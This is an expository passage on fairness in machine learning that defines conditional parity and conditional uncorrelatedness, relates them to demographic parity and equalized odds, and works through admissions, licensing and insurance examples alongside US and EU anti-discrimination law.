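# Conditional parity for learned representations and conditional uncorrelatedness as its first-order proxy

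## Representations, protected attributes and permissible attributes

Conditional parity is a fairness condition in machine learning. It requires that a model's output, or its internal representation of a person, not vary with a protected attribute such as race or sex among people who have the same permissible attributes, the traits on which a decision may properly depend. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) presents the condition as the common form of several earlier fairness definitions and applies it to representations. *Debiasing representations by removing unwanted variation due to protected attributes* (Bower, Niss and colleagues, 2018) proposes a weaker target, zero covariance between the representation and the protected attribute among people with the same permissible attributes, and calls it a first-order approximation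 of conditional parity.

### What a representation is, and why clean it once

A representation is the vector of numbers that a model computes from raw data and passes to later predictors. A word embedding, for example, represents each word as a vector, and arithmetic on these vectors reflects meaning, so "grandfather" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "grandmother". Ritov and colleagues recount that in a popular embedding trained on Google News articles, "engineer" minus "man" plus "woman" gave "homemaker". The embedding reflected gender associations in the articles as well as the meanings of words. Bower and colleagues use "representation" more loosely, for any vector that describes a person. In their experiment on predicting reoffending, the vector contains age, counts of earlier felonies and misdemeanours, and the grade of the current charge.

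From here on, r denotes the representation and y the outcome to be predicted. The protected attribute a is a trait, such as race or sex, on which decisions should not depend. The permissible attributes z are those on which decisions may depend.

The main reason to remove protected information at the representation stage is that one representation can feed many predictors. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) imagined an impartial party, perhaps a regulator, mapping each person's data to a cleaned representation. Vendors would then train whatever classifiers they wanted on the cleaned version alone, without building a fairness constraint into each one. How well this works depends on how thorough the cleaning is. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) warned that a downstream user with a more powerful model than the one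 that did the cleaning may be able to recover the protected attribute from what remains.

### Why deleting the attribute fails

The simpler remedy of deleting race or sex from the inputs, and changing nothing else, can fail when another input is a proxy, meaning a feature from which one can guess the deleted attribute. Ritov and colleagues write that car insurers have for decades charged drivers in predominantly minority neighbourhoods more than drivers in majority white ones, citing a higher risk of accidents. In a segregated area, a ZIP code is a good proxy for race, so an insurer that deletes race from its records but keeps the ZIP code can still charge drivers differently by race.

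Deleting the ZIP code as well discards information about local property prices, which a lender has good reason to use, as *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) points out. Dropping every feature that correlates with race makes predictions worse, but keeping some of them retains part of the racial information.

Deleting a protected attribute from a risk score's inputs does not prevent large disparities between groups. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores US defendants on their likelihood of reoffending, uses more than 100 factors, none of which is race. Yet among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk, according to the analysis that *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues,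 2017) takes as its starting point. Proxies for race may not fully explain this gap, since such gaps can also arise when groups reoffend at different rates.

### Independence and covariance

Removing protected information from a representation can be defined precisely with four terms from probability. A fictitious university described by Žliobaitė and colleagues can illustrate them. It has two programmes and 2,000 applicants, and most of the women apply to medicine, the more selective programme. The table gives the number admitted when the university treats the sexes equally within each programme and when it favours men.

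| Programme | Applicants | Admitted, equal treatment | Admitted, men favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, women | 800 | 160 (20%) | 120 (15%) |
| Medicine, men | 200 | 40 (20%) | 50 (25%) |
| Computer science, women | 200 | 80 (40%) | 70 (35%) |
| Computer science, men | 800 | 320 (40%) | 360 (45%) |
| Total, women | 1,000 | 240 (24%) | 190 (19%) |
| Total, men | 1,000 | 360 (36%) | 410 (41%) |

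Let r be the admission decision (1 for admitted, 0 for rejected), a representation with a single component. Let a be sex (1 for men, 0 for women) and z the programme.

Independence, written r ⊥ a, means that r has the same distribution for every value of a, so P(r | a) = P(r). Allocating places by lottery would achieve this. Even under equal treatment, the university's decisions are not independent of a, because it admits 36% of men and only 24% of women.

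Conditional independence, written r ⊥ a | z, means that r is independent of a among people who share a value of z, so P(r | a, z) = P(r | z). Each such group of people is a stratum. Under equal treatment, medicine admits 20% of both men and women and computer science admits 40% of both, so admission is independent of sex given the programme.

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. With E for the average, Cov(r, a) = E[ra] − E[r]E[a]. Under equal treatment, 360 of the 2,000 applicants (0.18) are admitted men, 30% of all applicants get in, and half are men, so the covariance is 0.18 − 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.03. It is positive because men have a higher overall admission rate. When r has several components, each has its own covariance with a.

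Conditional covariance is the same calculation within one stratum: Cov(r, a | z) = E[ra | z] − E[r | z]E[a | z]. For medicine, it is 0.04 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 0 under equal treatment and 0.05 − 0.17 × 0.20 = 0.016 when the university favours men.

Independence implies zero covariance, but the converse is false. Suppose that every woman scores 50 on a test, while half the men score 40 and half score 60. Both groups average 50, so the covariance between sex and score is zero, yet only men score 60. This gap cannot arise in the admissions example, because the average of a yes-or-no decision determines its whole distribution. It can arise in a representation with many finely graded components, because their averages leave much of the distribution undetermined. Cleaning a representation once is appealing because if r is independent of a, so is anything that a vendor computes from r alone.

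### Demographic parity and the complaint against it

The early work on fair representations aimed at independence without any conditioning, r ⊥ a. This is demographic parity, or statistical parity. Zemel and colleagues pursued it with a set of prototypes, which are points in the same space as the original data. Their method assigns each person to the prototypes with probabilities that are higher for nearer ones, and those probabilities become the representation. Training then minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

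α · L(parity) + β · L(reconstruction) + γ · L(prediction)

The parity penalty compares each prototype's average probability in the protected group with that in everyone else, and sums the absolute differences. The reconstruction penalty grows as the prototypes describe the original data less well, and the prediction penalty grows as they predict y less well. If the parity penalty is zero, the average prediction is also the same for both groups, because the predictor in this method is a weighted sum of the prototype probabilities.

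Statistical parity can permit unfair treatment. An employer could satisfy it at the interview stage by deliberately inviting unqualified members of the protected group and then rejecting them. Zemel and colleagues knew this, and designed the mapping partly so that similar individuals would also receive similar treatment.

The opposite complaint, that demographic parity forbids too much, led to permissible attributes. In the university example under equal treatment, the overall admission rates of 24% for women and 36% for men violate demographic parity, although no programme treats women differently from men. One way to equalise the overall rates at 30% is to raise the women's rate by six percentage points in each programme and lower the men's by six. But a woman who applies to medicine then has a 26% chance of admission, and a man has a 14% chance. Žliobaitė and colleagues call this reverse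 discrimination, and argue that existing methods produced it because they treated every difference between the groups as something to remove.

Real admissions data have the same structure. In the autumn of 1973, the graduate division at Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but a comparison by department showed a small bias in favour of women, who tended to apply to more competitive departments. Ritov and colleagues cite this case and also object to demographic parity more generally, because even a predictor that is always right violates it when two groups differ in the outcome y. They still find demographic parity suitable in some settings, such as allocating places at public secondary schools.

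However, an accepted justification seldom explains the whole difference between groups. In Adult, a standard income dataset, men work an average of 42.4 hours a week and women 36.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues use this example to show that equal average pay would give men less for the same hours. But men's average income is $30,400 and women's is $10,900. Men work about a sixth more and earn nearly three times as much, so hours alone seem unlikely to explain most of the gap.

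### From explainable discrimination to permissible attributes

To separate the part of a difference that has a justification from the part that does not, Žliobaitė and colleagues split the gap in acceptance rates into two terms:

D(all) = D(explainable) + D(bad)

They first estimate the admission rate each programme would have had without bias by taking the plain average of the men's and women's rates. Where the university favours men, this gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates, 24% of women and 36% of men would have been admitted overall, so the choice of programme explains 12 points of the gap. The observed gap is 41% − 19% = 22 points, and the remaining 10 are bad discrimination. They consider it a mistake to use each programme's actual overall rate instead. Medicine admitted only 17% of its applicants, partly because most of them were women, whose admission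 rate the bias had lowered, and a rule based on that figure would transfer the bias from sex to programme.

*Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, 2013), the longer version of this work, covers one or more explanatory attributes. For example, if many highly educated men and few highly educated women apply for a job, selecting on education favours men, and the paper treats that difference as neither undesirable nor illegal. The earlier paper leaves the choice of explanatory attributes to the law or to experts in the field. In its example, being a husband or a wife explains little because it nearly restates a person's sex, whereas working hours may be a fair reason for a difference in pay.

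Corbett-Davies and colleagues stated the idea as a condition on decisions, which they called conditional statistical parity. If d is the probability that a defendant is detained before trial, the condition is E[d | z, a] = E[d | z], where z holds the "legitimate" risk factors. For example, among defendants with the same number of prior convictions, black and white defendants should be detained at equal rates. They also showed that the rule that best protects public safety applies a single risk threshold to everyone, while the best rule under conditional statistical parity needs thresholds that vary with both race and the legitimate factors. People who think equal treatment means one threshold for everyone will object to these varying thresholds.

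In these papers, the split between a and z applies to decisions. Ritov and colleagues extended it to representations. They call attributes on which one may discriminate "discriminatory". For example, a woman at a consulting firm who claims unequal treatment compares herself with men in her own position, and so accepts that the firm may pay senior staff more. Bower and colleagues call such attributes "permissible", which is harder to misread.

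### Counterparts in law

Anti-discrimination law drew a similar line much earlier. In the United States, disparate-impact liability covers a practice that does not mention race or sex but falls more heavily on one group. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the traditional steps of such a claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. The plaintiff shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can answer with the business-necessity defence, that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that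 the test of any screening device, automated or not, is whether it measures what the job requires.

EU law allows objective justification. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, an apparently neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Neither test translates exactly into a list of permissible attributes, because a court weighs the reasons for a practice and the alternatives to it, whereas the statistical conditions take z as given. Still, the resemblance is close enough that *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) uses conditional statistical parity, with "legitimate features" in place of z, as one of its two core metrics.

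US federal agencies have reduced their enforcement of disparate-impact rules. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional and that employers need only show a practice to be reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose. In October, the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the June opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims.

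Such changes can affect which attributes belong in z. Žliobaitė and colleagues start with a large consultancy that rejected applicants with criminal records. By their account, a court found this discriminatory because a past conviction was not relevant to the screening. The Justice Department now counts criminal-background checks among the practices that are generally related to job performance. If z includes conviction history, a cleaned representation may keep the racial differences associated with convictions. Otherwise, it must remove them unless another permissible attribute accounts for them.

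## Conditional parity as a condition on a representation

### The definition

A claim of discrimination compares people who differ in a protected attribute but are alike in some other respect, and Ritov and colleagues build their definition on that comparison. A representation r satisfies conditional parity in the stratum z = z₀ if its distribution there is the same for every value of the protected attribute:

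L(r | a = a₁, z = z₀) = L(r | a = a₂, z = z₀) for all a₁ and a₂

L means the whole distribution, so equal averages are not enough. When r has several components, their joint distribution must be the same in each group. If the equation holds in every stratum, r satisfies conditional parity given z, which is the conditional independence r ⊥ a | z. The definition covers any random quantity, including a decision or a price. For Gaussian data, the paper gives a projection that turns a feature vector into one that satisfies the condition.

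An equivalent statement is P(a | r, z) = P(a | z). Someone who knows a person's permissible attributes learns nothing more about that person's race or sex from r.

Real data will rarely match exactly, so the paper adds an approximate version. In the stratum z = z₀, r satisfies ε-conditional parity if the largest distance between any two groups' distributions is at most ε:

max over a₁, a₂ of d( L(r | a = a₁, z = z₀), L(r | a = a₂, z = z₀) ) ≤ ε

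The paper leaves the distance d open. One common choice is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the difference in acceptance rates. The fictitious university that favours men by ten percentage points in each programme therefore satisfies the condition with ε = 0.10. If one ε has to cover every stratum, the stratum with the largest distance determines it, however few people that stratum contains.

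A check on decisions alone can miss a difference in the representation behind them. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives a hiring example with two strata, defined by education and experience. In the less qualified stratum, the model selects both men but only one of the two women, so parity fails. In the more qualified stratum, it selects the one man and the one woman, which the paper counts as fair. But the man's score is 0.8 and the woman's is 0.5, exactly the hiring threshold. If the employer raised the threshold to 0.6, it would still select the man but reject the woman. If the score satisfied conditional parity, selection rates for men and women would be equal within each stratum at every threshold.

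### Demographic parity and equalized odds as special cases

If z takes the same value for everyone, there is only one stratum, and conditional parity becomes demographic parity.

Conditional parity becomes equalized odds when the quantity of interest is a prediction ŷ and the true outcome y replaces z, giving ŷ ⊥ a | y. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means that the model has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires parity only when y = 1, where 1 is the advantageous outcome. *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (2026) writes predictive parity in the same form with y and ŷ exchanged, as y ⊥ a | ŷ.

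Ritov and colleagues use cannabis charges to show why the choice between demographic parity and equalized odds matters. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, black adults in Washington State were 2.8 times as likely as white adults to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. This comparison tests demographic parity, and it cannot separate biased policing from a difference in cannabis use. If y is whether a person uses cannabis, equalized odds compares users with users and non-users with non-users. A system that charged every user and nobody else would satisfy equalized odds, because the prediction is constant within each value of y, but it would violate demographic parity if the groups used cannabis at different rates.

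Equalized odds requires true outcomes, and demographic parity does not. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) counts this as an advantage of demographic parity, since true outcomes are often scarce in practice. Conditional parity given a licence or a department has the same advantage. Equalized odds also conditions on an outcome that nobody knows at the time of the decision. For example, a lender can look up an applicant's qualifications but not whether the applicant will repay.

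### What later predictors inherit

If r satisfies conditional parity, so does anything a vendor computes from it. Ritov and colleagues state this for functions of r, and it also holds for functions of r and z together because z is constant within a stratum.

To prove it, let v = h(r, z) be the output of a downstream predictor h. Take any stratum z₀ and any set B of outputs, such as all scores high enough for a loan. Let R be the set of representations for which h(r, z₀) falls in B. Then:

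P(v ∈ B | a, z = z₀) = P(r ∈ R | a, z = z₀) = P(r ∈ R | z = z₀) = P(v ∈ B | z = z₀)

The first and last steps only translate between v and r, and the middle step is conditional parity. The argument works for every B and every z₀, so v ⊥ a | z.

The proof holds however complex h is. Under exact conditional parity, r contains no protected information beyond what z already provides, so no model can recover more. This addresses Chouldechova and Roth's warning that a powerful model might recover protected information that a weaker one had missed. The proof also holds if the vendor trained h on biased outcomes, because h still takes only r and z as inputs, though such training may make h worse.

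The approximate version carries over too if d is total variation distance. The gap between two groups in the probability of v ∈ B equals their gap in the probability of r ∈ R, which is at most ε. It can fail for other distances. For example, if d measures how far one distribution must move to match the other, multiplying r by 100 also multiplies the distance by 100.

The guarantee does not hold if h also uses another feature w. If w is a ZIP code that correlates with race within strata, a predictor can ignore r and use w alone. The guarantee can fail even when w satisfies conditional parity by itself, so the pair (r, w) has to satisfy the condition jointly. For example, within a stratum, let r be a fair coin toss in both groups, recorded as 0 or 1, and let w be 0 if r equals a and 1 if it does not. Then w is also a fair coin toss in both groups, but a predictor with both features can recover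 a exactly, because a is 0 when r and w match and 1 when they differ. Two vendors could therefore each sell a representation that satisfies conditional parity, and a client who bought both could still treat the groups differently.

### A worked example: the licence

Suppose two groups are equally large, and 80% of group a = 0 and 20% of group a = 1 hold a licence (z = 1). Each person's score is r = z + noise, where the noise has mean zero and the same distribution for everyone.

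In both groups, the score is 1 plus noise for licence holders and noise alone for everyone else. Conditional parity therefore holds, although the mean score is 0.8 in group a = 0 and 0.2 in group a = 1.

A short calculation shows how large the overall difference can be. Each group's probability of an event B is an average over the two strata. Conditional parity makes the probabilities within strata equal, so only the weights differ:

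P(r ∈ B | a = 0) − P(r ∈ B | a = 1) = (0.8 − 0.2) × [P(r ∈ B | z = 1) − P(r ∈ B | z = 0)]

An employer that hires every licence holder and nobody else would hire 80% of one group and 20% of the other without violating conditional parity. For demographic parity to hold as well, the term in square brackets would have to be zero for every B. The score would then have the same distribution with and without a licence, so it would carry no information about who holds one. By the same algebra, with y in place of z, demographic parity and equalized odds conflict when two groups have different rates of a yes-or-no outcome and the prediction is informative.

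Forcing the groups' mean scores to match would break conditional parity. Subtracting each group's mean from its scores gives both groups a mean of zero, but licence holders then have a mean score of 0.2 in group a = 0 and 0.8 in group a = 1.

Conditional parity also does not hide group membership. If the noise is small, an observer who guesses a = 0 when the score is near 1 and a = 1 otherwise will be right 80% of the time, the same accuracy they could get by looking at the licence.

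### The Berkeley admissions data

The two conditions can give very different results, as department-level data from Berkeley show. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, 1975) examined 12,763 applications to 101 departments, 8,442 from men and 4,321 from women. They calculated that Berkeley would have admitted about 277 more women if admission had been unrelated to sex. But only four of the 85 departments they could analyse showed a significant bias against women, with a combined shortfall of 26 women, while six showed a bias against men, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

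The overall shortfall arose because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. They made up almost two-thirds of applicants to English but only 2% of applicants to mechanical engineering. Using each department's admission rate, Bickel and colleagues expected about 1,433 women to be admitted, and 1,493 were.

Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, list the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

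| Department | Women's share of applicants | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 82% | 62% | 20 |
| B | 4% | 68% | 63% | 5 |
| C | 65% | 34% | 37% | −3 |
| D | 47% | 35% | 33% | 2 |
| E | 67% | 24% | 28% | −4 |
| F | 48% | 7% | 6% | 1 |
| All six | 41% | 30% | 45% | −15 |

The overall admission rate is 15 percentage points higher for men than for women, but women have the higher rate in four of the six departments. When Freedman and colleagues weight each department by its total number of applicants, the average admission rate is 39% for men and 43% for women.

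Neither parity condition holds in this table. Women are at a disadvantage overall, but men are at a disadvantage in department A, where the gap is 20 points. Measured by total variation distance, the departure from conditional parity (ε = 0.20) is therefore larger than the departure from demographic parity (0.15). Because just 108 women applied to department A, the gap there adds only about one point to women's overall admission rate.

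Opposite biases in different strata can also cancel in an average. Bickel and colleagues imagine a department of machismatics with 400 male and 200 female applicants, and a department of social warfare with 150 male and 450 female applicants. If machismatics admits 250 men and 50 women, it admits 50 fewer women than its overall admission rate would imply. If social warfare admits 200 women and no men, it admits 50 more women than its rate would imply. These differences sum to zero across the campus, but conditional parity fails in both departments, so the definition has to require parity within each stratum.

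Demographic parity can also hold where conditional parity fails. The fictitious university could equalise its overall admission rates only by treating men and women differently within programmes. Ritov and colleagues conclude that neither condition implies the other.

### The argument for conditional parity

The case for making conditional parity the target for a representation has three premises:

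1. Decisions should treat people alike if they are alike in z.
2. z lists everything that may justify a difference in treatment.
3. Later decisions use only r and z.

If all three premises are true, cleaning r once is enough to make every later decision satisfy conditional parity, and the only remaining differences between groups are ones that z justifies. Ritov and colleagues do not number these premises, but their recommendation of cleaned features as a simple remedy for bias depends on all three.

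#### Should people alike in z receive the same treatment?

The general principle has wide appeal. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) derives conditional statistical parity, the version for decisions, from John Rawls's idea of equality of opportunity. Under that idea, people with the same talent and motivation should have the same prospects whatever their background. The derivation assumes that the legitimate attributes account for the outcome the decision is about.

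*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives the same condition from an egalitarian principle about benefits. The derivation requires that the value of a decision to a person not depend on the person's group or on the outcome y. A school place may roughly meet this requirement, but a loan often does not, since it helps a borrower who can repay and can harm one who cannot. If two groups with the same z default at different rates, equal approval rates will not give them equal benefits.

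Equal distributions also do not guarantee equal treatment. Suppose that, within a stratum, each man's r is a careful assessor's rating, and each woman's r is drawn at random from the men's ratings. The distributions match, so conditional parity holds. But an employer who hires the people with the highest r will hire capable men but effectively choose women at random. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a similar abuse of demographic parity, in which an employer selects men carefully and women at random. The women then perform worse, which gives the employer an excuse to discriminate later. Comparing the predictor's accuracy in each group would expose the problem.

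Conditional parity does not constrain how one stratum is treated relative to another. Ritov and colleagues contrast it with individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012. Individual fairness uses a measure of distance between people and limits the difference in their treatment to a multiple of that distance. Someone with nine years' experience should then be treated much like someone with ten. Under conditional parity with experience as z, an employer could treat them very differently, as long as it did so for every group. Individual fairness avoids this, but it requires choosing a distance measure, which is at least as contentious as choosing z.

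#### When z contains a proxy

Suppose z is a ZIP code and an insurer sets premiums by ZIP code alone. Everyone in the same ZIP code pays the same premium, so conditional parity holds whatever the premiums are, even if the insurer doubles them in every minority neighbourhood. Ritov and colleagues call the condition vacuous in such cases, because placing an attribute in z permits the insurer to discriminate on it. If ZIP codes were completely segregated, each would contain only one group, with no other group to compare.

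*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) considers an extreme version of conditional parity, in which z contains every input except the protected attribute. Conditional parity then reduces to the rule that an algorithm may not use the protected attribute. When that attribute is race, this means deleting race from the inputs, which fails because other inputs can serve as proxies for it.

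One reply is to condition on the trait that is supposed to justify using the proxy, rather than on the proxy itself. In their study of car-insurance quotes, Ritov and colleagues conditioned on the average cost of claims in a ZIP code rather than on the ZIP code. An insurer that charged more in minority areas than the claims there warranted would then fail conditional parity. This approach works only where the trait has been measured well.

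#### When z is too coarse

A short list of permissible attributes creates the opposite problem, because people in the same stratum may still differ in ways that matter to the decision. The Berkeley analysis assumes that men and women who apply to the same department are equally qualified. Bickel and colleagues state this assumption but later call it clearly false in its most extensive sense, since many women had not had the same preparation in mathematics. Equal admission rates would conceal discrimination if the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men, and unequal rates might be fair if the women were less qualified.

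Adding attributes to z can settle such doubts, but it can also excuse bias. In the lawsuit over Harvard's undergraduate admissions, the economist Peter Arcidiacono, testifying for the plaintiff, used a statistical model of past decisions to calculate that an Asian-American man with a 25% chance of admission would have a 36% chance if he were white and otherwise the same. David Card, testifying for Harvard, argued that the disparity disappeared when the model used a different set of characteristics, which included interview performance. If interviewers favoured white applicants, adding the interview ratings to z would make that favouritism permissible under conditional parity.

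How z describes an attribute can matter as much as whether z includes it. Suppose an employer dismisses gay men and lesbians. If z is sexual orientation, men and women within each stratum fare alike, so the dismissals satisfy conditional parity with respect to sex. If z is the gender a person is attracted to, the dismissals violate conditional parity, because women attracted to women lose their jobs and men attracted to women keep theirs.

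Ritov and colleagues discuss this question in connection with *Hively v. Ivy Tech*, a 2017 decision in which a majority of a US appeals court held that discrimination by sexual orientation always involves discrimination by sex. They argue that the first can occur without the second if z is the gender a person is attracted to. Their argument holds for an unusual employer who penalises both women and men for being attracted to men, but the same choice of z supports the court when an employer dismisses gay men and lesbians.

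The usual answer is to leave the choice to people with authority or expertise. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend domain experts or legal officers, because a decision-maker who picks the attributes can use them to game the condition. According to *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023), the legal scholars who introduced a related measure, conditional demographic disparity, want courts to choose in each case. That paper chose arbitrarily because no such experts were available, and developers who need a z before any case reaches court will often be in the same position. Ritov and colleagues defend their definition more modestly, arguing that any rigorous claim of non-discrimination depends on a choice of permissible attributes and that their definition forces people to state it.

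#### When discrimination has shaped z

In the licence example, suppose that the licensing board rejects qualified members of group a = 1. The difference between 80% and 20% is then partly due to discrimination, and an employer can satisfy conditional parity exactly while reproducing that difference in full in its own decisions.

Bickel and colleagues, who studied admissions data from Berkeley, thought the admissions committees were fair on the whole, but wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. If we condition on department, we treat the result of that socialization and education as a free choice.

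They reply that a remedy has to start by finding where the prejudice occurs. If admissions committees already treat men and women alike, changing admissions will not fix the schools, but a university can press schools to prepare girls and boys equally for every field. This argument is persuasive when someone else caused the difference, but much weaker when the decision-maker caused it, for instance if a department's reputation for treating women badly had deterred them from applying.

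Another option is to remove the attribute from z. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the US Supreme Court in effect refused to count a high-school diploma as permissible. The company required a diploma for better-paid jobs, fewer black candidates had one, and the court found that business necessity did not justify the requirement. If an attribute does matter to the job, removing it from z loses useful information, because the cleaned representation must then drop the part of the attribute that differs between groups.

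Equalized odds faces the same objection, with qualification replacing z. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine 20 male applicants, 16 of them qualified, and 20 female applicants, 2 of them qualified. An employer with nine jobs satisfies equalized odds by hiring eight qualified men and one qualified woman, half of the qualified people in each group. If well-paid parents can buy their children a better education, such hiring may preserve the gap in the next generation. They note that whether this counts against equalized odds is controversial, since repairing past unfairness is a separate question from measuring present unfairness.

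#### When a record stands in for an unobserved trait

The trait that would justify a difference, such as ability, medical need or actual offending, often can't be observed. A recorded outcome is used instead, and it may be biased. Makhlouf and colleagues give two examples. Police patrol minority areas more heavily, so arrests overstate crime there relative to elsewhere. In healthcare, a model predicted patients' future spending from their past spending. Black patients had spent less than white patients, so at the same predicted spending they were sicker, and white patients gained more from programmes of extra help. Parity given spending can therefore hide a large disparity given need.

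A model from Ritov and colleagues shows how a biased record can look fair. Let z be ability, which nobody observes, and let s be a test score. Group a = 1 has higher average ability by an amount m, and the test also overstates its members' ability by an amount b:

z = m·a + individual variation, with variance τ²
s = z + b·a + measurement error, with variance σ²

If b = (σ²/τ²)·m, the best estimate of ability from the score is the same for both groups. For example, if m, σ² and τ² all equal 1, then b is also 1 and the best estimate is s/2 for everyone. An admissions office then gains nothing by looking at group membership, and any rule that uses only the score satisfies conditional parity given s. But of two people with the same ability, the one from group a = 1 scores a point higher on average, so a rule that favours higher scores violates conditional parity given ability. Removing this bias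 from the test would make selection less accurate for an office that ignores group membership.

When the recorded outcome is untrustworthy, Makhlouf and colleagues recommend demographic parity, which does not use it. But demographic parity does not condition on anything, so it is open to the original objection that some differences between groups are justified.

Even an accurate record of the outcome can be the wrong thing to condition on. Ritov and colleagues illustrate this with an insurer that predicts a driver's accident risk from past driving. In their example, driving ability affects the driving record, future accidents and disability, since poor drivers have more accidents and accidents cause disabilities. The prediction uses only the driving record and does not penalise good drivers who are disabled, but it still violates equalized odds.

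Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that half of drivers are poor and half are good.

| | Poor drivers | Good drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 20% | 5% |
| Will have an accident | 40% | 10% |
| Rated high-risk from their record | 80% | 20% |

Suppose that disability, accidents and the insurer's rating are independent within each level of driving ability. Among people who will not have an accident, about 73% of disabled drivers are poor drivers and 64% are rated high-risk, while about 36% of other drivers are poor drivers and 42% are rated high-risk. Under equalized odds, this gap in ratings counts as discrimination, but it arises because disabled drivers in the example are more often poor drivers and avoiding an accident is only weak evidence of good driving.

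Their alternative, equalized counterfactual odds, uses a causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable in terms of its direct causes. It replaces the equation for disability with a random draw, leaves the other equations unchanged, recomputes the outcomes and predictions, and applies equalized odds to the results. The condition is ŷ* ⊥ a* | y*, where a* is the random draw and y* and ŷ* are the recomputed outcome and prediction. In the driving example, random assignment breaks the link between disability and ability. Among drivers who avoid accidents, 40% of both disabled and other drivers are then poor drivers, and the insurer rates 44% of each group high-risk.

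This condition and counterfactual fairness are both conditional parity applied to a modified world. Counterfactual fairness compares the predictions a person would receive with different values of a, given what is known about that person. A perfect prediction always satisfies equalized counterfactual odds but can violate counterfactual fairness.

The weakness of the counterfactual approach is that its conclusion depends on the causal model. Ritov and colleagues assume that disability affects neither driving ability nor the driving record. If police stopped disabled drivers more often, for example, disability would affect the record and the prediction could be discriminatory. Data on drivers may not show which model is right. Conditioning on the driving record instead of on accidents would also clear the insurer without any causal model, but the condition would again be vacuous because the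 prediction uses only the record.

#### When decisions use more than r and z

The premise that later decisions use only r and z is perhaps the easiest to violate. A bank may add its own customer data to a cleaned representation, and the coin-toss example shows that this can restore the information the cleaning removed. A manager who interviews the applicants will see much of what r leaves out.

Moving a representation to a new population can also break the guarantee, even if nobody adds a feature. Conditional parity depends on how r, a and z are distributed in a particular population. If a feature is unrelated to race within strata in one city but closely related to it in another, a representation that includes the feature can satisfy conditional parity in the first city and violate it in the second.

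A contract or regulation could forbid vendors from using additional features, in the spirit of the impartial party that Zemel and colleagues imagined. A regulator can also check the final decisions, since the definition applies to them as well as to r. Ritov and colleagues provide a statistical test for this. It treats the algorithm as a black box, but the regulator still needs to know each person's protected and permissible attributes.

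## Conditional uncorrelatedness and the conditions that resemble it

### The definition

Conditional parity requires the whole distribution of r to match across groups in every stratum. Bower and colleagues set a smaller target for a cleaned representation. A representation satisfies conditional uncorrelatedness if its covariance with the protected attribute is zero in every stratum:

Cov(r, a | z = z₀) = 0 for every z₀

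If r has several components, each must have zero covariance with a. With two groups and a 300-component representation, that makes 300 equations in each stratum. If a is also a vector, for example with a 0-or-1 indicator for each race, every component of r must have zero covariance with every component of a.

Several other conditions set a covariance to zero or require averages to match, so they are easy to confuse with conditional uncorrelatedness. A developer who checks the wrong condition can miss large differences between groups.

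### Why conditional parity implies it

Bower and colleagues state that conditional parity implies conditional uncorrelatedness. The proof takes one line:

E[ra | z] = E[ a · E[r | a, z] | z ] = E[ a · E[r | z] | z ] = E[r | z] · E[a | z]

The first step averages r within each group, where a is constant. The second uses conditional parity. Within a stratum, r has the same distribution in every group and therefore the same mean, so E[r | a, z] = E[r | z]. The third takes E[r | z] outside the average because it is constant within a stratum. Since Cov(r, a | z) = E[ra | z] − E[r | z]E[a | z], the covariance is zero.

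The second step needs only equal means, so a condition weaker than parity is enough. That condition is conditional mean independence, E[r | a, z] = E[r | z]. And if the covariance is zero in every stratum, its average over strata, the expected conditional covariance, is zero too. The conditions therefore form a chain:

conditional parity ⇒ conditional mean independence ⇒ conditional uncorrelatedness ⇒ zero expected conditional covariance

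*The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez, 2026) describes these conditions in terms of functions of the two variables. Conditional parity holds exactly when, in every stratum, every bounded function of r has zero covariance with every bounded function of a. One such function equals 1 if a score exceeds a cutoff and 0 otherwise. Conditional mean independence requires zero covariance between r itself and every function of a. Conditional uncorrelatedness requires it only between r and a, and therefore between any linear function of r and any linear function of a.

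None of the arrows in the chain can be reversed in general.

### Equal means with different distributions

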